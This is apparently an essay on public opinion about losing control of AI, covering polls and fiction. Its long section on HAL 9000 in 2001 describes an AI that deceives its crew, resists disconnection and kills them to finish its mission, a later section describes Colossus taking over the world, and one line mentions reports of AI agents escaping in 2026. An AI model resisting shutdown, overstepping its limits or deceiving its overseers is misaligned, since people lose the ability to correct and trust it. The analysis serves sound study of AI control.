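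Open answers can be hard to classify. Kelley and colleagues put mentions of robots, science fiction and the Terminator under "futuristic" rather than "worrying", but they could not tell whether a respondent who wrote only "Terminator" found AI frightening or was just reminded of a film.

### When Americans became more concerned

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of a question Pew has asked six times since 2021, about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited.

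| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew worded the question the same way in both surveys, though it had used slightly different wording in 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The group with mixed feelings shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5, so most of the newly concerned probably had mixed feelings before.

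OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, too late for most respondents to have used it. By the following summer it was famous, and leading researchers and executives had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings.

A second study found a similar change at about the same time. For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to samples of about 1,200 American adults in late 2021 and in April and May 2023. People felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023, when 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. If both studies measured the same shift, at least part of it had happened by May 2023.

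Since then, Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, while AI systems have improved enormously and hundreds of millions more people have started using them. Gallup (2026), in a survey run with Bentley University, found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. Its questions cover AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026. The overall balance of concern and excitement can therefore stay the same while what people are concerned about changes. None of these surveys tracks whether people think humans can control AI.

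### Lost control in the newspapers before 2016

For earlier decades, newspapers provide a rough substitute for polls. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark the hopes and fears it expressed. One of the fears was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems, which the researchers illustrated with *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films.

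The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s to the 2010s, but the total was still small, at 231 mentions in 30 years. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs were not about that topic. Requiring two readers to mark a paragraph removed those errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

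The rise is probably real despite these problems, because a rule that was equally loose throughout would not by itself produce an upward trend. Fast and Horvitz found a similar increase in comments about AI on Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Even with more talk of lost control, optimistic articles about AI in the *New York Times* outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. A newspaper's coverage also doesn't show what its readers believed. Journalists may have been reporting a debate among scientists that most of the public had not noticed.

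### Other countries

Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in 2019, before chatbots became popular, and found that first reactions to AI differed between countries. The share who expressed worry was 33% in Canada, 31% in Australia and France, 30% in the United States, 21% in Brazil, 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India.

Some of this contrast comes from the samples. Kelley and colleagues used online panels, which in poorer countries leave out many people and overrepresent city dwellers. Their Indian sample was 70% male and had an average age of 30. They warn that members of Indian panels are especially likely to give answers they think will please. South Korea is a better comparison with the West because nearly everyone there is online. South Koreans were less worried than Americans and much less excited, but more often described AI as useful. Kelley and colleagues report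 no questions about whether people can control AI.

A survey by SWPS University in Poland came closer to asking whether AI can be controlled. It found that 47% of respondents were worried about AI becoming independent of humans, and the question distinguished this worry from concern about misuse.

The most recent comparison of countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), is mainly about regulation. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could work out how much each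 one affected people's choices. Having to choose also prevented respondents from calling every aim important, as they could in AP-NORC's poll.

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance, even though Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. People in China may want the state to direct AI without slowing it down. They may also be reluctant to criticise something their government promotes.

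Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who considered AI's consequences for society unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety. This doesn't show how belief in our ability to control AI affects that preference, because someone could expect engineers to keep every AI system under control and still have no idea what the technology will do to jobs or politics.

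## How 2001: A Space Odyssey portrays HAL 9000 and the loss of control

When a poll question leaves "AI" undefined, some respondents may picture HAL 9000, the computer in Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The film shows in detail how a crew loses control of HAL but doesn't explain why HAL turns against them. Viewers and critics have proposed four main explanations, and each implies a different way of preventing the disaster.

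### How the crew lose control

The spaceship *Discovery* is travelling to Jupiter with five people aboard. Three are in hibernation, and the other two, David Bowman and Frank Poole, have little to do because HAL runs the ship. Shmoop's study guide *2001* quotes HAL telling a BBC interviewer that computers of its series are "foolproof and incapable of error". It also quotes Poole's later remark that HAL controls every aspect of the ship's operations. The men have given up most of their control before anything goes wrong, much as in the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

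HAL also knows why the ship is going to Jupiter, but Bowman and Poole do not. Scientists have found a black monolith buried on the moon, the first evidence of intelligent life beyond Earth, and the monolith has sent a radio signal towards Jupiter. Mission control has told HAL to keep this secret, so the two men are supervising a computer without knowing all its instructions.

Trouble starts when HAL predicts that the AE-35, a unit that keeps the ship in contact with Earth, will fail. Bowman retrieves the unit from outside, but he and Poole find nothing wrong with it. An identical 9000 computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. Human oversight has worked so far, because a second computer has caught the error. The two men then shut themselves in a small spacecraft called a pod so that HAL can't hear them discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

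Before Bowman and Poole can act, HAL uses a pod to kill Poole while he is outside the ship. When Bowman goes after him in another pod, HAL cuts off the life support of the three hibernating astronauts and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman, who has left his helmet behind, opens an emergency airlock with the pod's mechanical arms and crosses a short stretch of vacuum. He then climbs into HAL's circuit compartment and pulls out its memory modules one at a time, while HAL pleads with him, loses its faculties and sings "Daisy Bell".

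The crew's plan to switch HAL off depends on HAL not finding out. Bowman regains control only because he can work the airlock and the memory modules by hand. By then four people are dead, arguably enough harm to meet even Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition of loss of control.

### What Kubrick left out

Kubrick originally planned for the film to explain more. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) draws on his archive to show that he discarded a prologue of interviews with scientists, all of the narration and much of the explanatory dialogue. Meanwhile, his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, kept the explanations in the novel he was writing from the same material. Kubrick told Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that the novel was much more explicit, which he thought inevitable in a verbal medium.

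The film also leaves open whether HAL has feelings. Bowman tells the BBC that HAL acts as if it has emotions, but that nobody can truthfully say whether they are real. Kubrick was more definite in a February 1966 draft, quoted by Abrams, which describes HAL as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". Clarke settles the question in the novel by narrating HAL's thoughts.

The novel's events also differ from the film's. In the novel, the order to disconnect HAL comes from Earth, and the antenna fails while the message is arriving. After killing Poole, HAL opens the airlocks while Bowman is trying to revive the other crew members, and Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter with its own oxygen. The standoff outside the ship, the film's most famous scene, is not in the book.

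### A malfunction

The false report about the AE-35 is the best evidence that HAL simply breaks down. HAL also makes a small mistake when analysing a chess game with Poole, who doesn't notice. Szczerbakiewicz (2026) adds in *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy* that Kubrick completed and then cut two scenes about HAL's mental instability, one of which included a diagnosis of "neurotic symptoms".

In a 1997 essay reissued as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls HAL's supposed infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL stands for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer". A heuristic program saves time by abandoning possibilities that look unpromising instead of checking them all, so it will sometimes discard the right answer. It can be extremely reliable but never infallible. HAL's mistake therefore needs no special explanation, and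 the crew's real error was to depend so heavily on a machine that was bound to fail eventually.

Kubrick told Gelmis that HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" after its mistake because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility. This helps explain how a wrong prediction could lead to murder. A malfunction alone might explain accidental deaths, but HAL plans the killings and gives reasons for them.

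Even if HAL malfunctioned, better testing before launch might not have revealed the problem, because the computer on Earth was the same model and gave the right answer. Szczerbakiewicz argues that HAL reported the fault deliberately, to change the subject after sounding Bowman out about the mission's secrecy. In that case, engineers looking for a technical defect would have found nothing.

### Contradictory orders

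Clarke's novel instead attributes HAL's mistakes to a conflict between its design and its orders. HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately, but mission control ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. According to Shmoop's *Need to Know*, the planners feared that the two men would reveal the purpose in their broadcasts to Earth. HAL becomes aware of a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" and begins to make mistakes. The passage quoted in LitCharts' *2001* compares HAL's state to human guilt.

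Clarke expanded on HAL's motives in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, reactivates it and finds that the order to keep the monolith secret contradicted its basic purpose of processing information "without distortion or concealment". Killing the crew allowed HAL to obey both instructions, since there would be nobody left to deceive. The order came from Heywood Floyd, a senior space official, in the book, but from the White House in the 1984 film version.

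By this account, HAL's designers did their job properly, but someone else gave it a secret order that it could not reconcile with its design. Testing HAL before it received the order would not have revealed the problem. The remedy is for one person or body to check all of a system's instructions for conflicts, including any kept secret from the people working with it.

The 1968 film gives less evidence for Clarke's explanation. HAL mentions "extremely odd things about this mission", and a recording that plays after its shutdown reveals that HAL knew the secret all along. A viewer can connect the secrecy with the killings, but no character does. Clarke's explanation is therefore authoritative for his books, but Kubrick left it out of the film and gave a different one in interviews.

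### Fear of disconnection

Even in the novel, secrecy explains HAL's mistakes better than it explains HAL's decision to kill. LitCharts' chapter summary suggests that HAL might have coped with the conflict if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. HAL sees disconnection as an "unimaginable state of unconsciousness" and sets out to defend itself.

The film supports this reading more directly than it supports the one about secrecy. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* quotes the exchange outside the ship, in which HAL tells Bowman that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and cannot allow that. As Bowman removes the modules, HAL repeats that it is afraid.

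To prevent this, engineers would need to build a machine that accepts being switched off. Clarke offers a hopeful version in the novel *2010*, where the crew can escape only by leaving HAL behind to be destroyed. Chandra tells HAL the truth, and it agrees to help. In the film of *2010*, the crew lie to HAL at first because they fear it will refuse to fire the engines. The crew survive in both versions, but they don't fully control HAL, because their escape depends on its consent.

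### Loyalty to the mission

Before HAL mentions disconnection, it gives Bowman another reason for keeping him out: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." HAL can finish the mission without the crew, and in the novel it has orders to do so in an emergency. Szczerbakiewicz concludes that HAL considers betraying the mission worse than killing people who don't understand it, and that responsibility lies with mission control, which put the mission above everything else.

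In this reading, HAL would resist being switched off even if it weren't broken, confused or frightened, because a disconnected computer can't complete a mission. AI researchers have since made the same point about goals in general. Better testing might only confirm that HAL was determined to succeed. Mission control would have to state the goal differently, for example by telling HAL to reach Jupiter only if it can do so without harming the crew, and to stop whenever the crew tell it to.

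HAL first puts the mission at risk by reporting a fault that doesn't exist, and loyalty alone doesn't explain why. Clarke's novel combines several causes. Secrecy leads to mistakes, the mistakes lead to the threat of disconnection, and HAL then fears being switched off and has emergency orders to carry on alone. Removing any one of these causes might have saved the crew.

### Whether HAL is to blame

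In his essay, Dennett asks whether HAL could be guilty of murder. In English and American law, murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. *Mens rea* consists of purposes and beliefs rather than feelings, so lacking emotion would not excuse a computer.

Dennett begins with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. We can sensibly say that Deep Blue wanted to win and believed a pawn was undefended, because this helps to predict its moves. But Deep Blue could not examine its own beliefs and aims, an ability Dennett considers necessary for moral responsibility. HAL apparently can. For instance, it notices that a situation is new to it and complains of suspicions it can't put out of its mind.

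That makes HAL a candidate for blame, but Dennett also considers the excuses that a human defendant might offer:

- **Insanity:** HAL may have suffered something like an emotional breakdown, which would reduce its responsibility.
- **Brainwashing:** its training may have left it unable to respond to new evidence and argument.
- **Duress:** it may have killed in self-defence.

Dennett finds the case for duress fairly strong but does not reach a verdict. Bowman removes HAL's memory modules without smashing them, so disconnecting HAL is closer to putting someone in a coma than to killing them. But HAL may not have known the process was reversible. If it also believed that its absence would ruin the mission, it faced a dilemma that people can recognise.

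This argument complicates control, because if HAL is enough of a person to be guilty of murder, the crew need a moral justification for switching it off. A safety engineer would prefer an off switch that people can use without having to justify it morally. David Stork, who edited the book in which the essay first appeared, thinks the problem is remote. In his introduction to the 2020 version, he expects that for quite some time the guilty mind will belong to a person misusing AI.

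### What the experts contributed

Kubrick wanted the film's computer to be plausible and asked dozens of organisations for technical advice. In a September 1965 memo, he asked his colleague Roger Caras to find "a mad computer expert", preferably from IBM, to help with dialogue and jargon. The BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces the memo.

Kubrick rejected IBM's design for a forerunner of HAL. He later asked Caras whether IBM knew that the story was about "a psychotic computer". Szczerbakiewicz suggests that Kubrick toned down HAL's madness for fear of losing IBM's support. However, correspondence quoted by Abrams shows that Caras explained the killings to IBM, which did not object as long as its name was not associated with the equipment failure. IBM later demanded that its logos be removed from *Discovery*'s instrument panels.

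Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), advised Kubrick and visited the set. Stork writes that only Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing. But in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky recalled that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, and that he knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine. Minsky may have influenced what HAL could do, but he probably didn't suggest its rebellion.

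The British mathematician I. J. Good seems a more likely source for that idea. In 1965 he predicted that a machine more intelligent than any human would design even better machines, starting an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Kubrick consulted Good, but there is little evidence of what Good told him. An obituary on MacTutor, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, says only that he "must have seemed the obvious man" to ask, and Special Collections at Virginia Tech, where he later taught, says that HAL "presumably" owed much to him. HAL also doesn't behave much like Good's machine, since it never designs a successor and one man disables it by hand.

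Kubrick told Gelmis that people would soon share the world with machines at least as intelligent as themselves. He claimed that most advanced computer theorists believed a machine that was cleverer than people and learned from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love and envy. Such a machine, he said, could become as incomprehensible as a human being and have a nervous breakdown. This prediction was about machines with emotions, so it doesn't apply to an unfeeling computer that pursues a badly stated goal.

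Garfinkel (1997) writes in *Happy Birthday, HAL* that Clarke thought computers would never be able to read lips, and that Kubrick insisted on the lip-reading scene. According to *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, Clarke told Stork that it was the only scene in the film he found implausible, so he evidently did not find HAL's killing of the crew implausible.

### What seemed realistic in 1997

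In Clarke's novel, HAL became operational in January 1997. To mark the occasion, Stork published *HAL's Legacy*, in which researchers compared HAL with real computers. According to Hubbard's (1997) *Review of HAL's Legacy*, the researchers thought computers were close to matching many of HAL's separate abilities but far from combining them.

- **Speech:** Raymond Kurzweil reported that about a tenth of American emergency-room doctors were already dictating their reports to computers. Joseph Olive thought that synthetic speech was steadily approaching the human voice.
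- **Vision:** Azriel Rosenfeld wrote that programs could reliably recognise facial expressions such as fear and anger. Stork found that watching a speaker's lips helped computers to recognise speech, though not to do without the sound.
- **Conversation:** Roger Schank believed that programmers could already build a computer capable of HAL's kind of dialogue, as long as it kept to subjects it had been prepared for.
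- **Emotion:** Rosalind Picard expected computers to recognise their users' feelings, and also discussed giving them emotions of their own.
- **General intelligence:** Minsky and Douglas Lenat thought that the missing ingredient was broad knowledge and common sense. Lenat's team had spent more than a decade writing everyday facts into a database, such as that people who die stay dead.

One estimate put general intelligence between 4 and 400 years away, a range wide enough to show how little anyone could predict. Hubbard credits the estimate to Minsky, but Andrew Boyd, an engineer, attributes it in a radio talk to John McCarthy, another founder of the field.

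The contributors mostly judged whether anyone could build HAL, not whether anyone could control it. The book has a chapter on reliable computing, but reliability is only part of control. Common sense, which Lenat wanted to give computers, could make control harder. Garfinkel points out that HAL would need common-sense facts like Lenat's both to look after the crew and to work out how to get rid of them.

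### Asimov's robots and Colossus

In early drafts of *2001*, the computer was much more law-abiding than HAL, and it refused orders because it was following rules that people wrote. In one draft, a robot called Socrates refuses to cut off the oxygen to two hibernating volunteers, citing the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In a later version, a computer called Athena cites "Directive 15" and won't let Bowman leave the ship unattended, so he has to change its program while the antenna he wants to recover drifts away.

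Szczerbakiewicz quotes Asimov's three laws, listed in order of priority, from the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

Asimov's robots usually go wrong while obeying these laws. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. The weak order and the robot's unusually strong instinct for self-preservation balance out, so it circles the selenium pool. One of the men ends the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which works because the first law, protecting humans, outweighs everything else. In Clarke's novel, HAL faces similarly conflicting instructions, but nothing in its design ranks human life above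 them.

The computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* works as its makers intended. The United States gives Colossus control of its nuclear missiles so that human error can't start a war, and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, launches missiles when the two governments cut the connection, and announces that it will keep the peace by ruling the world. Bowman can still reach HAL's memory, but the designers of Colossus have left no way in. The danger came from the job they gave it and their decision to make it unstoppable, so better testing would not have helped.

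### "I'm sorry, Dave"

When Bowman orders HAL to open the pod bay doors, it replies, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The scene is effective largely because HAL refuses to save Bowman's life as politely as if it were turning down a routine request.

Writers and advertisers now expect people to recognise HAL's reply. In 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail at the start of the new century, Apple recreated HAL for an advertisement called "It was a bug, Dave". It implied that the killings were a malfunction caused by a date error. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Szczerbakiewicz quotes, calls the reply "one of the most famous lines ever said by a computer" and attributes "murderous intent" to HAL. David Gunkel, a scholar of technology, told Northern Public Radio that the scene raises the question of who is responsible when a machine does harm.

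People use the line in such varied ways partly because they usually quote it without the reasons HAL gives next. Without those reasons, the line fits almost any machine that refuses an instruction, including a chatbot that declines to help with a crime because its developers designed it to.

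## The view that fiction misleads the public about control

Many researchers think films like *2001* have given the public a false picture of how AI could go wrong. They argue that storytellers show machines rebelling too often because a plot needs conflict, and give machines bodies, feelings and ill will because it needs characters. They also fear that people who worry about a distant rebellion will overlook the harm AI already does.

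The fullest statement of this view is *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in 2018. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, produced it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, after four workshops with more than 150 AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and others. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the Leverhulme Centre helped write it. *Portrayals and perceptions* warns that "false fears may misdirect public debate", and that governments might then stifle a useful technology or waste time regulating a danger that never arrives. It also warns that exaggerated hopes may lead governments to regulate the industry too little.

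The workshops gathered expert opinion and did not measure how stories affect people. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's accompanying announcement, also called for more diverse portrayals to "secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". This is a different aim from accuracy, because a more accurate picture of AI would not necessarily make people more confident in it.

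### How often fictional machines rebel

The Royal Society points out that a story about a perfect world is dull because nothing goes wrong in it. Studios also prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes. *The Terminator*, for example, had five sequels between 1991 and 2019. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at one of the workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

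Films about control don't always end in rebellion, and many fictional machines are obedient. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) examined 134 popular science fiction films and sorted the 108 robots and AI systems in them by role, appearance and behaviour. Of the 59 that worked as servants or assistants, 49 were loyal to their owners and 10, or about one in six, were not. These figures leave out soldiers such as the Terminator, so they don't show what share of all fictional machines turn on people. They also count R2-D2, the loyal robot in *Star Wars*, the same as a machine that tries to wipe out humanity.

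Written science fiction gives a similar impression. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 fictional AIs, mostly from Japanese and American novels, which six critics and a writer helped to choose. Two experts scored each AI from 0 to 1 on features such as friendliness to humans, and their scores agreed closely. The researchers then used a computer to sort the AIs into four groups, whose average friendliness ranged from 0.56 to 0.84. Skynet is in the group of AIs that run infrastructure, which averaged 0.82.

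However, measuring friendliness is a poor way to count rebellions, because a friendly AI can still be beyond human control, like the benevolent Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The experts also chose works for their variety and left out characters that resembled earlier ones. If 20 authors had copied Skynet, only the original would have made the list, so the study can't show how often audiences see a rebellious machine.

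Two other studies suggest that stories about AI tend towards extremes. *Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) analysed 34 films and franchises and found that robots were usually either people's friends or their enemies, with friends slightly more common. *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), a student project at SWPS University, coded the themes of Western films and series. It describes many stories in which AI cures illness or makes work easier, and many in which AI takes over. The students chose the works partly by intuition, so their study is a better guide to the range of stories than to how common each kind is.

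Loyal machines seem to be at least as common in fiction as rebellious ones, although the rebels may be more memorable because they drive the plot. Whether storytellers exaggerate the risk depends on how often real AI systems would escape control once they were more capable than people. Nobody knows that, so even an exact count of loyal and rebellious machines in fiction wouldn't settle the question.

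### Bodies, malice and consciousness

There is better evidence that fiction makes AI too much like a person. Saffari and colleagues classed 74 of their 108 machines as humanoid. The Royal Society gives several reasons, including that film-makers need parts for actors and that fictional machines often do jobs people used to do. Real AI is often software embedded in a larger system. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) gives examples of systems that help doctors detect breast cancer and emergency services respond to floods.

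Fictional AIs are more consistently conscious than they are human-shaped. Osawa and colleagues divided 115 fictional AIs into four groups. Three of the groups, containing 97 of the AIs, had average consciousness scores between 0.81 and 0.85, but only one of those three scored high for human shape. HAL is in a group of conscious machines that work alongside people but look nothing like them.

Portraying AI as conscious matters for beliefs about control because it encourages audiences to look for a motive such as fear or hatred. But an AI system might resist being switched off just to finish its task, without feeling anything. A viewer who has learned from films that only a conscious machine would rebel may therefore worry too little about an unconscious one, although critics usually accuse fiction of causing too much fear.

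Critics sometimes simplify the films too. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024), a review of nine studies, restates the case against fiction. It gives HAL as an example of the stereotype that AI is cold and emotionless, although HAL pleads for its life in the film. The review's search terms included "negative stereotypes", which made it more likely to find studies with the same concern.

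Some surveys suggest that people find AI more frightening when it has a body. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) describes a Royal Society survey in which Britons feared AI in self-driving cars and household devices more than AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. In Poland, SWPS University found that 48% of people were concerned about AI taking human form, and about as many were concerned about it becoming independent of humans. Fiction may have contributed to both results, but people also have a good reason to fear self-driving cars that doesn't depend on fiction, because the cars can kill someone.

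People may also judge real robots differently from fictional ones. *Why we don't always want science fiction technology in the real world* (World Economic Forum, 2015) reported that people liked human features more in fictional robots than in real ones. However, this finding concerns how people want robots to look, not what they think robots might do.

### The Terminator as a stock image

Journalists often illustrate articles about AI with the T-800, the robot from *The Terminator* with a metal skeleton and red eyes. According to the Royal Society, by 2018 many British news outlets favoured this image for stories about AI safety, partly because of tight deadlines and the need to attract readers. Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction* cites a German survey in which 76% of people aged 16 and over mentioned the Terminator when asked which intelligent machines they knew from films, books or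 comics.

The comparison also turns up in stories with little connection to the film. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?* reports a poll on whether Britons expect killer robots to become reality, but it also covers their opinions of driverless cars and household robots. A reader who saw only the headline might think the whole poll was about war with machines.

The picture also leaves out the part of the story that concerns control. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacked humanity after its operators tried to switch it off, and a T-800 protects a boy because people have captured and reprogrammed it. A photograph of the robot suggests that the danger lies in armed robots rather than in the computer network that commands them.

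Some AI researchers object to this imagery because it encourages people to see human-like minds in ordinary software. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list it among the conditions that help inflated claims about AI spread. They were responding partly to excitement over a study that had recovered the map coordinates of places from a language model's internal workings. They obtained rough coordinates from a small, untrained neural network after feeding it data that included noisy versions of the coordinates. They criticize how people interpret evidence of intelligence, but they don't show that a capable AI system would be easy to control.

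### What Britons told Cave, Coughlan and Dihal

If fiction misleads the public, one would expect people to hold some of the extreme beliefs found in stories. Cave and Dihal identified four hopes in English-language stories and other writing about AI, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope that AI will give people power over their enemies comes with the fear that AI will turn on its owners.

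*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) tested how widely the British public shared these hopes and fears. A market research firm working for the BBC invited an online panel of more than 20,000 people, and 1,078 completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI answered the main questions. They read a short definition of AI, then rated eight statements, shown in random order, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and separately from unlikely to likely. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned or unlikely, and scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

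| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease (hope) | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen the country's military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
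| Uprising (fear) | Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation (fear) | Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality (hope) | Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

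More people were concerned than excited about every fear and about two of the hopes. Respondents considered an uprising the fourth most likely of the eight outcomes, and between 20% and 23% of each age group expected it to affect them personally.

However, "uprising" was the researchers' label. The statement was only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", with no mention of rebellion or of people being unable to switch a computer off. Someone who expected computers to outperform people at most tasks could call it likely while assuming that people would stay in charge. The 30% therefore doesn't measure how many Britons expected a revolt.

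Only 14 of 622 respondents mentioned fiction when they described AI in their own words, and just two of those named *The Terminator*. A quarter mentioned robots, which may owe something to fiction. People may have absorbed ideas from films without mentioning them, but the survey can't show where their ideas came from.

Differences between social groups aren't clear evidence of the Terminator image's influence either. Tabloid newspapers often illustrate AI stories with the T-800, so Cave and colleagues were surprised that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of the uprising idea (39%, compared with 47% of better-off respondents). Men were more likely than women to have heard of it (48% compared with 39%). The researchers suggest this may be because science fiction has mostly been aimed at boys and young men.

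In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents said they did not feel able to influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old for anyone to listen to them. Others thought that technology would advance whatever anyone did, that companies would ignore them, or that they lacked the expertise. One respondent wrote that "our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

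These people doubted their own influence over companies, scientists and governments, rather than an engineer's ability to switch off a machine. These doubts are also hard to attribute to films about rebellious robots, since several respondents said politicians and businesses never listen to them about anything.

### Distant dangers and present ones

The media scholars Paolo Bory, Simone Natale and Christian Katzenbach (2025) distinguish "strong" AI narratives, about future machines that are virtually indistinguishable from humans, from "weak" ones, about how existing systems work and affect people. *2001* is a strong narrative, while a news report about software that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud is a weak one. Executives and politicians also tell strong narratives, so the charge that fiction distracts people from present harms applies to them too. Bory and his colleagues want public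 debate to give more room to weak narratives.

The Royal Society adds that many present problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure, are hard to turn into a gripping story. Even the debate about jobs can go wrong if people imagine a robot taking over a worker's whole job and overlook the effect of new kinds of business. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) makes a related criticism of opinion research, saying that it typically treats AI as a single thing instead of asking about specific uses.

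This charge assumes that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about others. The American polls show little sign of that, since fear of losing control did not displace worries about the economy or the concentration of power.

Fiction can also draw attention to a current problem. In a commentary published with the SWPS students' report, Anna Mazgal of Wikimedia Europe asks whether European politicians discussed banning predictive policing because of evidence or because enough of them had seen *RoboCop*. If the film influenced them, it drew their attention to a technology that police forces were already using.

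The line between distant and present dangers has also moved. In 2018 the Royal Society wrote that many stories dealt with things "decades if not centuries away". News reports about the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 are about loss of control, but they are weak narratives because they concern existing systems. The Royal Society's web page for the project, *AI narratives*, now carries a notice that it may not represent the latest thinking or the Society's current position.

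Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that frightening images of nuclear power had helped the industry build safety into its culture. The organisers concluded that extreme fears may lead people to consider safety early in a technology's development. An exaggerated story could therefore have a good effect, although it might also lead people to guard against the wrong kind of accident.

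### News as another source of ideas

Most people also hear about AI from the news, which has often been more optimistic than the films, as Fast and Horvitz found in *New York Times* coverage. Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal used software to measure the tone of news articles and concluded in 2020 that the results did not support claims of a negative bias against AI.

Readers saw this coverage as well as fiction, though it would have made little difference if fiction had been the public's main source of ideas. Those who worried may have given a few alarming articles more weight than many cheerful ones. These studies predate ChatGPT, so they can't show the tone of coverage in 2026.

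### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, also objects to *Terminator* comparisons. In a 2007 essay he described them as generalising from fictional evidence. When he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They knew the events were fictional but reasoned from them as if they were historical examples.

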